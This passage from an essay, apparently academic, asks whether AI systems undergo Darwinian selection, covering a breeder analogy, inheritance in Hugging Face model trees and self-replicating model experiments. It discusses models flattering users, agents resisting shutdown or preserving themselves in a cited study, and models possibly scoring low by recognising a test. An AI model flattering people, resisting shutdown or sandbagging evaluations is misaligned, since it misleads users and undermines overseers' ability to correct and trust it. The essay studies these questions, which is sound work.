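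Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behavior, with no understanding of genetics. He adds that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. This claim is too strong, because if users prefer a model that flatters them and the developer builds the next version from it, successful flattery affects which model has descendants. The developer is still a breeder, but is selecting for apparent usefulness.

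### When breeders choose badly or stop checking

Human control can fail without any selfish machines. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study what happens when a system improves toward the wrong target. In their model, each member of a lineage chooses one of two behaviors, and only those whose choice suits the conditions leave offspring. If conditions suit the first behavior with probability *p*, the lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. When the actual fraction is *f*, the growth it loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

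*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the lineage starts with *f* at 0.5, for a loss of 0.08. If its evaluator wrongly selects for 0.9, the lineage ends up with a loss of 0.15. Its score has improved, but it is worse adapted than at the start, and trying more variants only gets it to that point sooner. Natural selection on actual offspring could eventually correct the error, but the breeder's own test would not.

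Companies that act as AI's breeders may also stop paying for tests. Suppose that testing a widely used model costs one company 5 and produces a benefit of 20, shared equally among 100 companies. The company that pays for the test spends 5 and gets back only 0.2. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes this as a public-goods problem and argues that natural selection favors people who let others do the work of keeping AI aligned. An owner who breeds a vicious dog is often the first person it bites, so Boudry's comparison with many independent dog owners leaves out this problem.

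### Family trees of real models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of inheritance among real models. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many listings include the earlier model that a model came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. They compared the models' documentation and labels such as language, license and task. Members of the same family were more alike than random pairs, as expected if models inherit traits.

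Siblings, however, were more alike than parents and children. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child independently changed 15% of its parent's traits, it would share 85% with its parent, but two siblings would share only about 72% (0.85²), apart from coincidences. The observed pattern makes sense if developers tend to make the same changes to the same parent. For instance, models that handled many languages tended to have descendants labeled only for English. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that variation in AI is directed.

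Licenses, which set the terms for using a model, changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases of inheritance. They usually became more permissive, sometimes apparently violating the parent's terms. So the original developer does not fully control what later developers do with a model, as Müller and colleagues argue. Merges of two or more models were much rarer than ordinary finetuning, so the recorded trees are less tangled than Boudry and Friederich might expect, although they do not show when a company imitates a rival's methods. The records are also incomplete. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that over 60% of models on the site lacked information about their ancestry.

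These changes belong to the second term of Price's equation, the average change from parent to offspring, so they don't demonstrate selection. Selection belongs to the first term and would appear as a link between a trait and the number of descendants. Labels are also little evidence of motives, since we can't tell from a model's license whether it resists shutdown.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole models as organisms and defines their fitness as performance on a range of tests. This definition suits breeding models for ability, but it leaves out any advantage a model gets from being hard to remove. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey doubts that current language models reproduce in the Darwinian sense. They accumulate changes through retraining, which Rainey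 calls "persistence without descent".

### What selection for persistence would look like

A population of AI systems could evolve without human breeders only if the systems copied themselves and passed on their differences. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking for five things: independent copying, inheritance, variation, selection pressure, and access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

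Researchers have produced some of these in a small experiment. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a model wrote out a "genome", a program that could develop into a new model. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 genomes were exact copies. The rest had mutations, all lethal. The researchers then gave the genome comments, which the computer copies but never runs. One mutant passed a mutation in a comment to all 20 of its children, and one of those children passed it to all 20 of its own. This demonstrates copying and inheritance, but selection can't favor a change in a comment, because comments don't affect how the program runs.

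Even a complete evolutionary loop might select only for usefulness. To find selection for persistence, researchers would need to compare equally useful models that differ in how hard they are to remove.

| Observation | Selection for usefulness predicts | Selection for persistence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two models are equally useful, but one is harder to remove | Similar numbers of descendants | More descendants for the one that is harder to remove |
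| A trait makes models less useful but harder to remove | It becomes rarer | It can spread |
| Switching to another model becomes easy | Little change | The advantage of being hard to remove shrinks |

The trait would also have to pass from one version to the next. Boudry similarly argues that deception would count as Darwinian only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations. A model that resists shutdown after a single training run does not meet this standard.

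The SURVAIVAL study found that agents preserved themselves far less often on Gemini 4 Argon than on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is some evidence against selection for persistence, and we would expect such a drop if AI systems were being bred for docility. But this is only one pair of models, and a model could also score low because it recognized the test, as Ofria's programs did.
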